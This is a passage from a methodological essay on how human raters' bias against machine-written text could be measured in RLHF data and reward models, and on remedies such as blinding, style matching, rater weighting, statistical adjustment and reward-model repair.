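The developer would start with prompts whose answers someone can verify, such as programming tasks with hidden tests or questions about a supplied document. Each prompt needs one correct and one wrong response from a person, and one of each from a model. The wrong responses must look like the correct ones, or raters could reject them without checking anything. For *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), researchers had a language model write wrong answers about a set of articles, then edited them to match the correct answers in format and level of detail. Real mistakes might work even better, because someone has already believed them.

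The test should use the project's existing raters, keep their usual guidelines and pay, and mix the test pairs into their normal queue. Each response is labeled at random as human-written or machine-written.

For each response, let M be 1 if the label names a machine and 0 if it names a person. Let H be 1 if a person really wrote the response, and W be 1 if the response is wrong. The rater's score for it is then

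score = b_M·M + b_H·H + b_W·W + b_MW·M·W + b_MH·M·H + b_HW·H·W + b_MHW·M·H·W

and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

log-odds of choosing A = position effect + score(A) − score(B)

The position effect accounts for any habit raters have of clicking on the left-hand response. The difficulty of the prompt cancels out because both responses answer the same prompt.

| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
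| b_M | Effect of a machine label on a correct, machine-written response |
| b_H | Advantage of a correct response by a person over a correct one by a machine, when both carry human labels |
| b_W | Effect of being wrong, for a machine-written response with a human label |
| b_MW | Further effect of the machine label when the response is wrong |
| b_MH | Further effect of the machine label when a person wrote the response |
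| b_HW | Further effect of being wrong when a person wrote the response |
| b_MHW | How much b_MW changes when a person wrote the response |

The key coefficient is b_M, because it isolates the effect of the stated source on correct responses of the kind a developer wants the policy to produce. If b_M is −0.3, the AI penalty for such responses is 0.3 points. If b_W is −1 and a model wrote both responses, the correct one wins 73 percent of comparisons when both are labeled human, but 67 percent when only the correct one is labeled machine. The penalty therefore adds about 6 false rejections per 100 comparisons. The most direct way to estimate b_M is to compare correct, machine-written responses that carry different labels.

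Nahar and colleagues' results show why the equation needs b_MW. The labels affected ratings only for fallacious comments, so on that study's five-point scale b_M would be about 0 and b_MW about −0.8. Ignoring correctness would give an average penalty of about 0.4 points, and a reader might conclude that raters had marked down good comments too.

A mixed-effects model can also let b_M vary from rater to rater, which is useful because an average of −0.3 could mean that every rater applies a small penalty, or that one rater in five applies a penalty of 1.5 points and the rest apply none.

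### Following the bias into a reward model

Random labels suit the regression but are little use for training a reward model, because the penalty raters apply to the "machine" label would be unrelated to the text and the model would learn only noise from it. To test whether the bias reaches a reward model, the developer needs separate groups of raters who judge the same pairs of human and machine responses with correct labels, swapped labels or no labels. The developer then trains one reward model on each group's choices, using the same starting model and settings.

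If a human label is worth *a* points to raters, the reward model's gap between human and machine text should be 2*a* higher after training on correct labels than after training on swapped ones. With *a* at 0.28, the value from the literary-style experiment, the two gaps would differ by 0.56 if the reward models learned the whole bias. A difference of 0.28 would mean they had learned half of it. The developer should repeat each training run a few times, since reward models differ somewhat by chance.

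Developers often judge a reward model by how well it predicts rater choices they held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test can't reveal a bias if the held-back choices came from the same pool of raters as the training data. The reward models instead need a test set of verified responses, including pairs of a correct machine-written response and a wrong human-written one. If the bias causes false rejections, the model trained on correct labels should get more of those pairs wrong than the model trained on swapped labels.

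An ordinary project, where one model writes both responses, could use a simpler test. The developer tells half the raters nothing about authorship and tells the other half, truthfully, that a model wrote both responses. If suspicion distorts the uninformed raters' choices, a reward model trained on those choices should give lower scores to correct responses that look machine-written, such as those with bullet points, than one trained on the informed raters' choices. This is probably the most useful version of the test, because it measures what happens in normal data collection and involves no false labels.

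### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose the developer wants to compare how often raters choose a response under two different labels. To detect a difference d between two shares near 50 percent, each arm (group of raters under one condition) needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d² ≈ 3.92 / d²

independent judgments. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Halving d quadruples n.

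These figures are too low if each rater makes many judgments. Twenty choices by one person who dislikes machine-written text provide less information than one choice from each of 20 people. The design effect described earlier for groups of raters also applies here, so the required n grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater.

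| Difference to detect | Independent judgments per arm | 20 per rater, ρ = 0.05 | 20 per rater, ρ = 0.286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7 points | 209 | 408 | 1,345 |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 3,058 | 10,089 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 19,110 | 63,053 |

The 0.286 comes from *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, where differences between raters accounted for 28.6 percent of the variance in quality ratings. It is probably too high for preference pairs, because much of it reflects how generous each rater is, which cancels out when the same rater compares two texts. The 0.05 is a guess. A small pilot with the project's own raters would give a better figure than either. The developer should also spread the judgments over many prompts, since judgments of the same text are correlated too, with the text accounting for another 19.1 percent of the variance.

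Haverals and Martin found a gap of 13.7 points between correct and swapped labels, but much smaller gaps could matter. A two-point gap corresponds to a penalty of only 0.04. If the reward model learned that penalty in full and β (which sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point) were 0.1, the odds of the more machine-like of two equally good responses would still fall by a third.

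Testing whether the label affects correct and wrong responses differently takes more data, because the developer is comparing two differences. To detect a 5-point gap between them, the developer needs 3,136 independent judgments for each of the four combinations of label and correctness, or 12,544 in all. That is four times the total for a simple comparison of two labels.

### Threats to validity

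Raters who guess the test's purpose may try to look fair. For this reason, Haverals and Martin kept each participant in one labeling condition. Randomly assigning labels within one rater's queue is riskier, because a rater who recognizes model output well will notice that many labels are wrong. The developer could ask raters afterwards what they thought the project was about.

Asking raters about authorship can create the suspicion the experiment is meant to measure, as may have happened with Zhu and colleagues' blind raters. But the developer still needs some estimate of what raters in the unlabeled arm suspect. The developer could ask a separate group only to guess authorship, then check whether the main group gives lower ratings to the responses that the guessing group finds most machine-like.

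A label can also carry prestige, as Queneau's name may have done in Haverals and Martin's experiment, or imply more than it states. "A person" and "a language model" would be safer. Even plain labels can be interpreted in different ways, so Altay and Gilardi defined "AI-generated" for some participants. The label made participants skeptical if they were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or if they got no definition, but not if they were told that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft.

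Excluding inattentive raters can itself introduce bias. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* dropped people who could not recall their instructions, which left 268 with the AI label, 218 with the human label and 155 with no label. If the groups started equal, at about 310 each, the study lost half of the no-label group but about a seventh of the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. It is safer to analyze everyone as originally assigned and report the attentive raters separately.

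Deception is harder to justify with employees than with volunteers. Zhu and colleagues defend swapped labels as brief, harmless and necessary, which is a reasonable defense when strangers do a few short tasks. Employed raters depend on their instructions being true, and those who discover a false label may distrust the next set of guidelines. The developer could get raters' consent to occasional false information and explain the test afterwards.

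Another option is to tell raters that the labels are unreliable. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a survey in which some respondents learned that a platform's AI labels could be wrong in either direction. A developer could truthfully tell raters that three labels in four are correct. A rater who believed this would put the chance of machine authorship at 75 percent for a machine label and 25 percent for a human one. That gap is half as wide as with fully trusted labels, so the effect would be about half as large and the test would need four times as many judgments.

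### Checking raters as they work

A single experiment would miss a bias that builds up over months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to look for slow changes in what they call rater state, meaning a rater's mood, attention and self-control during the work. Their untested hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. Their planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model on 200 prompts and test only whether their measures of emotional style work.

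The audit could be adapted to the AI penalty. Because developers rarely record how raters feel, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using proxies: the share of distressing prompts in a rater's recent work, the length of sessions, and the dates on which guidelines changed. A developer could instead count the model errors a rater has recently seen and check whether that rater then becomes harsher on machine-sounding responses. The developer would have to allow for changes in topic and model, since a new model may write worse.

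A more basic objection is that some recorded choices may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that developers should check this before deciding how to combine raters' answers. (This is another version of the paper that discusses the word "helpful".) Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people give answers on subjects they have no opinion about. In one public dataset, the same rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An AI penalty measured on pairs of replies like that one would be weak evidence of how raters treat answers they care about.

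Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. The 18.6 percent is probably too high, because it appears to combine two comparisons. Their appendix describes drawing five raters at a time and comparing the verdicts with those from the full pool. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent half of raters and for 11 with the less consistent half, a total of 28, or 18.7 percent of 150. Removing the inconsistent raters alone would have flipped only the 17, about 11 percent.

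Their measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It is high when a rater's scores vary widely among prompts on the same theme, but some of those prompts are more harmful than others, and a careful rater should score them differently. Either way, the filter did more than remove noise, because the more consistent raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average. A developer who filters raters for consistency should therefore compare b_M between the raters kept and those dropped, to check whether the filter favors people with a stable prejudice.

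Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters 5 to 8 percent of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between. By their estimate, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The same repeats could test for the AI penalty. A rater would first judge a pair with no information about authorship, and later judge it again after learning, truthfully, that a model wrote both responses. Raters would judge other pairs twice without that information, to measure how often they reverse their judgments anyway. If they reversed 15 percent of their judgments without the information and 25 percent with it, the information would account for roughly 10 percentage points.

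## Ways to prevent or correct the bias

The easiest remedy is to tell raters that a model wrote both responses, as NVIDIA's guidelines do. Any fixed penalty for machine-written text then applies to both responses and cancels out. A developer can't truthfully say this when a person wrote one of the responses, and raters who expect a model to make mistakes may still prefer whichever answer is easier to check.

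### Hiding the author

When a project compares people's answers with a model's, the obvious fix is to stop raters from finding out which is which. OpenAI tried this in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The reward model learned from comparisons between two of GPT-3's own answers, so authorship mattered mainly in the final evaluation, where raters compared the model's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit.

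Reddit answers rarely cite sources, so the researchers removed citations from the model's answers, since they would have shown raters which answers were the model's. They also hired new raters who had never seen the project's detailed instructions and gave them much shorter ones. These raters preferred the model's answer to the Reddit answer 69 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

The researchers conceded that the model still wrote in a different style from Reddit users, which made the comparison "less blinded". They put more trust in a second comparison, between the model and people who had answered questions with the same browsing tool. Both cited sources and wrote in similar styles, and raters preferred the model's answers 56 percent of the time.

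Removing the citations could make authorship harder to guess, but it could also make each guess affect the ratings more, because raters who can't easily check the facts may rely more on their opinion of the source.

DeepMind took nearly the opposite approach with GopherCite, a model that supports each answer with a quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) kept the model's evidence for their own comparison with Reddit answers. They used only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, and dropped unusually long or short Reddit answers. They then merged each model answer with its quotation, using a randomly chosen template that imitated how a person might cite a page.

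Raters preferred GopherCite's answers 42.9 percent of the time. The disguise was only partial, because the model's claims were still shorter on average than the Reddit answers. Raters often chose according to an answer's structure rather than its content, and one said it was hard to decide between answers that gave much the same information in different words. Requiring a link also raised the standard of the Reddit answers, since those with sources tend to be better than average. This is one reason the 42.9 percent can't be compared with WebGPT's 69 percent.

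### What style matching removes

A developer could have a language model rewrite both responses in the same style before raters see them. If this works, raters suspect both equally of being machine-written, so their bias doesn't affect which one they prefer.

Style is often part of what makes an answer good, and rewriting responses into uniform paragraphs removes it. Numbered steps make a proof easier to follow, and cautious wording shows which claims are uncertain. Raters can't reward features they don't see, so the reward model won't learn that they matter. Rewriting may also tidy up a muddled explanation or introduce a mistake, in which case raters are judging an answer that the policy didn't produce.

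The developer could limit the loss by splitting the task between two groups of raters. One group would judge whether the rewritten responses are correct. The other would be told, truthfully, that a model wrote both original responses, and would judge how well they are presented. This roughly doubles the cost, and the developer still has to decide how much presentation should count. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind tried this in the two projects above.

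### Giving raters something to check

In the creative-writing experiments, asking people to rate objective quality did not shrink the penalty. A narrower question might work better if it gives raters something to check. Menick and colleagues asked raters whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation showed that the whole answer was true, before asking which answer they preferred. Raters who compare a claim with a quotation have less need to rely on their general opinion of machines.

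Even with these questions, raters marked only 83.5 percent of a set of human reference answers as both plausible and supported, although people had chosen both the answers and the supporting paragraphs. Some of those paragraphs may have been inadequate, but the other rejections were presumably the raters' mistakes. A supported answer can also be false if the quoted page is wrong. GopherCite did no better than earlier models at avoiding common misconceptions.

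Giving raters a verified reference answer makes checking even easier, which should shrink any penalty that comes from low expectations of machines. It wouldn't reduce a penalty that comes from simply disliking machine-written text. Raters might also reject a valid proof because it uses a different method from the reference. If a question has one short correct answer, a program can often compare the response with the reference, so the developer doesn't need a rater.

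### Test items with known answers

Developers can mix test items with known answers into a rater's normal work, or use such items to decide whom to hire. Menick and colleagues compared contractors' preferences with their own on a set of test questions and kept only the contractors who agreed with them at least 85 percent of the time. All the training data came from these contractors, whom the researchers called "super raters".

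Screening raters on test pairs with known correct answers removes careless raters but can miss prejudiced ones. Suppose that in 10 percent of the pairs, the correct answer sounds machine-written and the wrong one sounds human. A rater who gets half of those pairs wrong but 92 percent of the others right scores about 88 percent overall and passes. If the researchers who chose the correct answers share the prejudice, it may even raise the rater's score. The correct answers should therefore come from something like a program's test results, not from the researchers' own preferences.

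A better test would present the same correct and wrong answers in both styles. Suppose raters choose the correct answer 70 percent of the time when only it sounds machine-written, and 90 percent of the time when only the wrong answer does. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the correct answer scores about 0.85 points higher than the wrong one in the first case and about 2.20 points higher in the second. The penalty for sounding machine-written is half the difference, about 0.67 points.

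With 20 pairs in each arrangement, the margin of error for a single rater would be nearly 0.9 points, which is too wide for deciding whom to dismiss. Averaging over 100 raters would narrow it to about 0.09, but some of the loss could still be a fair reaction to bad style. To separate that reaction from bias, the developer could tell half the raters that a model wrote both answers and see whether the loss is smaller among them.

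### Showing raters what the model can do

Some false rejections come from outdated beliefs about how often a model is right. After their experiment with driving videos, Dandekar and colleagues recommended telling raters about a model's known limitations and regularly showing them examples of what the current version does. They warned that the examples must be representative, because a developer who hides the failures is manipulating raters.

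This is harder with text than with driving, because a rater may not notice a wrong proof the way anyone would notice a car crash. The developer would therefore have to show verified results alongside the answers. Seeing mistakes can also lower raters' trust in the model, as happened with the forecasting model in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies. Raters who come to trust the model more will probably accept more of its wrong answers.

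### Weighting some judgments more than others

Another approach is to keep all the judgments but give some less weight. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists several versions as open questions. Developers could ask raters how confident they are and give less weight to their unsure choices, or to poorly calibrated raters, such as those who are right only 60 percent of the time when they say they are 80 percent sure. Other open questions in the agenda are whether it would help to pool several raters' answers, let raters discuss a response before judging it, or give them more time, even if that means collecting fewer judgments.

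Weighting ratings by confidence works poorly if prejudiced raters are sure of themselves. Two raters who confidently reject a correct proof would outweigh one who hesitantly accepts it. Weighting by calibration is safer, but only if the developer measures calibration on questions with known answers, including some where the correct answer sounds machine-written. Discussion among raters might expose a prejudice that only one rater holds, but it is unlikely to expose one they all share.

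Some methods try to identify reliable raters without any known answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) that standard training treats a 3-to-2 vote like a unanimous one. Their algorithm guesses the true preference for each pair, estimates how often each rater matches those guesses, and uses the estimates to improve the guesses, repeating until the results settle. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which the apparently reliable raters agree. They report better results than with standard methods.

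This method would fail if most raters shared the same bias. Suppose four of five raters reject correct answers that sound machine-written. The algorithm would treat the majority's choice as correct and rate the one fair rater as unreliable. The algorithm's agreement score runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, and a 4-to-1 vote among equally reliable raters scores 0.28. If the algorithm rates the four's reliability at 0.9 and the fair rater's at 0.5, the same vote scores 0.46, so the wrong choice gets more weight in training.

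Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting each rater's contribution to the reward model's loss by how consistently that rater answers. This would reduce the influence of raters who answer at random, but a consistently biased rater would keep full weight.

### Adjusting for authorship

Developers can also correct for the bias after raters have made their choices. They would train the reward model with the authorship term from the earlier formula, b · (m_A − m_B), to account for the penalty, then leave the term out when scoring new responses. The values of m could come from the labels that raters saw, or from a separate group asked to guess who wrote each response.

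Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, already makes a similar correction for style. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) explains that the site added differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to its Bradley-Terry model to estimate how people would vote if every answer had the same style. The adjusted ranking has been the default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

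The adjustment goes wrong when style and quality are correlated. Suppose raters take 0.35 points off responses that sound machine-written, and the developer has no separate measure of quality. The fitted term then captures the whole average difference between machine-sounding and human-sounding responses, including any real difference in quality. Leaving the term out sets that difference to zero:

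| True quality lead of machine-sounding responses | Lead in raters' choices | Lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | +0.15 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.35 | 0 |
| −0.50 | −0.85 | 0 |

The adjustment is right only in the middle row. In the top row it makes the data worse by removing the small lead that raters' choices still gave the better responses. In the bottom row it hides that machine-sounding responses really are worse.

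The effect of bold text is hard to isolate in real votes because the estimate depends on which other features the analysis includes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from a French leaderboard on answers from 116 models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 20 percent higher odds of winning when the analysis included only formatting, but 11 percent higher odds when it also included length and language.

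The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. One climbed 43 places and another fell 48. If the adjustment had removed only bias, the ranking should have moved closer to independent measures of ability, but it showed no sign of doing so. Across 38 models, the unadjusted ranking correlated at 0.72 with a broad index of capability. Adjusting for formatting gave 0.70, and the full adjustment gave 0.64. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be due to chance. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that better models may simply format their answers better, and that only an experiment that changes presentation while keeping content fixed could separate bias from quality.

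More data of the same kind helps only up to a point. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain that no amount of such data can separate the effects of two features of a text that always occur together, and that separating strongly correlated features takes a great deal of data. In ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.9 between style and quality multiplies the number of judgments needed by about 5, and a correlation of 0.99 by about 50. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting the missing combinations of features. For authorship, these would include correct answers in a casual human style and wrong answers in polished, machine-like prose.

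They also warn about data in which users write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, may ask questions that produce technical answers and also like such answers more than other people do. Similarly, people who distrust AI may ask different questions from people who don't, and if an adjustment doesn't account for this, a difference between users could look like an effect of style.

A safer correction would add back a penalty measured in an experiment, such as the test with random labels described earlier. Adding 0.35 points to machine-sounding responses gives the right answer in all three rows of the table. But the developer would need to know how strongly raters suspected that each response was machine-written, and a penalty measured with explicit labels could be too large for raters who only suspect it.

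### Correcting many judgments with a few

It may be easier to collect a small set of trustworthy judgments and use it to correct a large set of biased ones. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this for model judges, using human ratings as the trusted judgments. They did not test whether the method could also correct human raters' bias against machine-written text.

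Suppose raters who don't know who wrote the responses judge 10,000 pairs and choose the more machine-like response 41 percent of the time. The developer picks 1,000 of these pairs at random and gives them to raters who know that a model wrote both responses. On those 1,000 pairs, the informed raters choose the machine-like response 51 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the uninformed raters. The 9-point difference estimates the bias, and adding it to the original 41 percent gives a corrected rate of 50 percent.

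The method applies the same idea to the training loss:

corrected loss = loss on the large set − (loss on the small set with biased choices − loss on the small set with trusted choices)

If the two sets contain different kinds of responses, the method also reweights the small set to resemble the large one. This works only if every kind of response in the large set has a reasonable chance of appearing in the small set. For example, a few hundred trusted judgments of short answers would provide little information about long proofs.

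In their main tests, the researchers took existing preference data, reversed 40 percent of the choices at random, and then restored the original choices for a fifth of the pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, a model trained on this mixture without correction beat the reference summaries 65.0 percent of the time. Correction raised this to 78.8 percent, close to the 80.4 percent from training on all the original choices. Because the reversals were random, these tests don't show how well the method would remove a prejudice.

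In another test, a larger language model supplied trusted judgments to correct those of a smaller one. The two models agreed on only 62 percent of pairs. Correction raised the trained model's win rate in dialogue from 72.3 to 79.1 percent, compared with 83.7 percent when the larger model judged every pair.

The method may help less with human raters because they disagree so often. In the example above, the 1,000 trusted judgments alone would estimate the true share with a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the two groups of raters disagreed on only 10 percent of pairs, combining both sets would reduce the error to about 1 point. If they disagreed on 35 percent, as researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study did when comparing summaries from the same policy, combining the sets would raise the error to about 1.8 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the large set. Having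 several raters judge each pair would help, as would a version of the method that gives the trusted judgments extra weight.

The ratings in the small trusted set must also be free of the bias. Removing the author's name isn't enough if raters can still guess from the style who or what wrote the text, as the WebGPT researchers feared. If the trusted raters share the other raters' bias, the estimated bias will be close to zero and the correction will change almost nothing.

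### Repairing the reward model

Developers can also try to remove a bias after the reward model has learned it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes a way to do this for five habits of language models: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers had a model rewrite responses to exaggerate one habit at a time. They also had it rewrite the plainer versions, so that the two responses in each pair differed mainly in that habit. For each habit, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

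On average, the habits had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. For length, the correlations were +0.67 and −0.09. Raters had favored some of the habits in the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses used a list, for instance, they had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models can turn a slight imbalance in the data into a strong preference. A penalty on machine-written text might grow in the same way, although they didn't test one.

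To correct reward models that favored a habit such as using jargon, researchers looked for training pairs in which neither response showed the habit. GPT-4o rewrote the losing response to add it, and the original winner stayed the winner. Training on these pairs taught the reward models not to prefer a worse answer because it showed the habit.

The repair reduced the models' disagreement with the majority of human judges from 39.4 to 32.5 percent of the test pairs. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent over lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent over flattery. The models had not favored either feature more than people did, so the repair overcorrected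 them.

To counter a bias against machine-written text, a developer could rewrite losing responses to sound more human, which would train the reward model not to score a worse answer higher for sounding human. Doing only this could train it to penalize a human tone, so a balanced set would make half the losing responses sound more human and half more machine-like.

A correction for this bias would be hard to evaluate by agreement with human judges, which is how *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measured success. If the judges penalize machine-written text, a reward model that has the same bias will look accurate, and a corrected one will look worse. Developers would need to test the model against verified answers instead.

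Other methods change how the reward model works. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes splitting what the model extracts from a text into factors that should affect the reward and factors that shouldn't, such as the length of a mathematical solution. Telling the two apart is difficult because raters' choices alone can't show whether they marked down a feature such as numbered steps for a good reason.

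### Replacing the raters

Using language models as judges would remove human prejudice from the ratings but introduce the models' own biases, and models may react more strongly to authorship labels than people do. Averaging repeated ratings from the same model is unlikely to reduce the label bias, since Haverals and Martin found the same bias when they removed all randomness from the models' output.

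Developers can hide authorship from a model judge more easily than from a person, because they control everything the model reads. They should remove labels and file names that reveal the source, and should not mention where the responses came from. Hiding authorship does not remove a model judge's other preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, model judges chose the more flattering response roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

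Developers could use human ratings to correct such preferences, as Xia, Xia and colleagues designed their method to do. But the method treats the human choices as the truth. If the raters distrust machine-written text, the correction will pass that distrust on to training that relies mostly on model judges.
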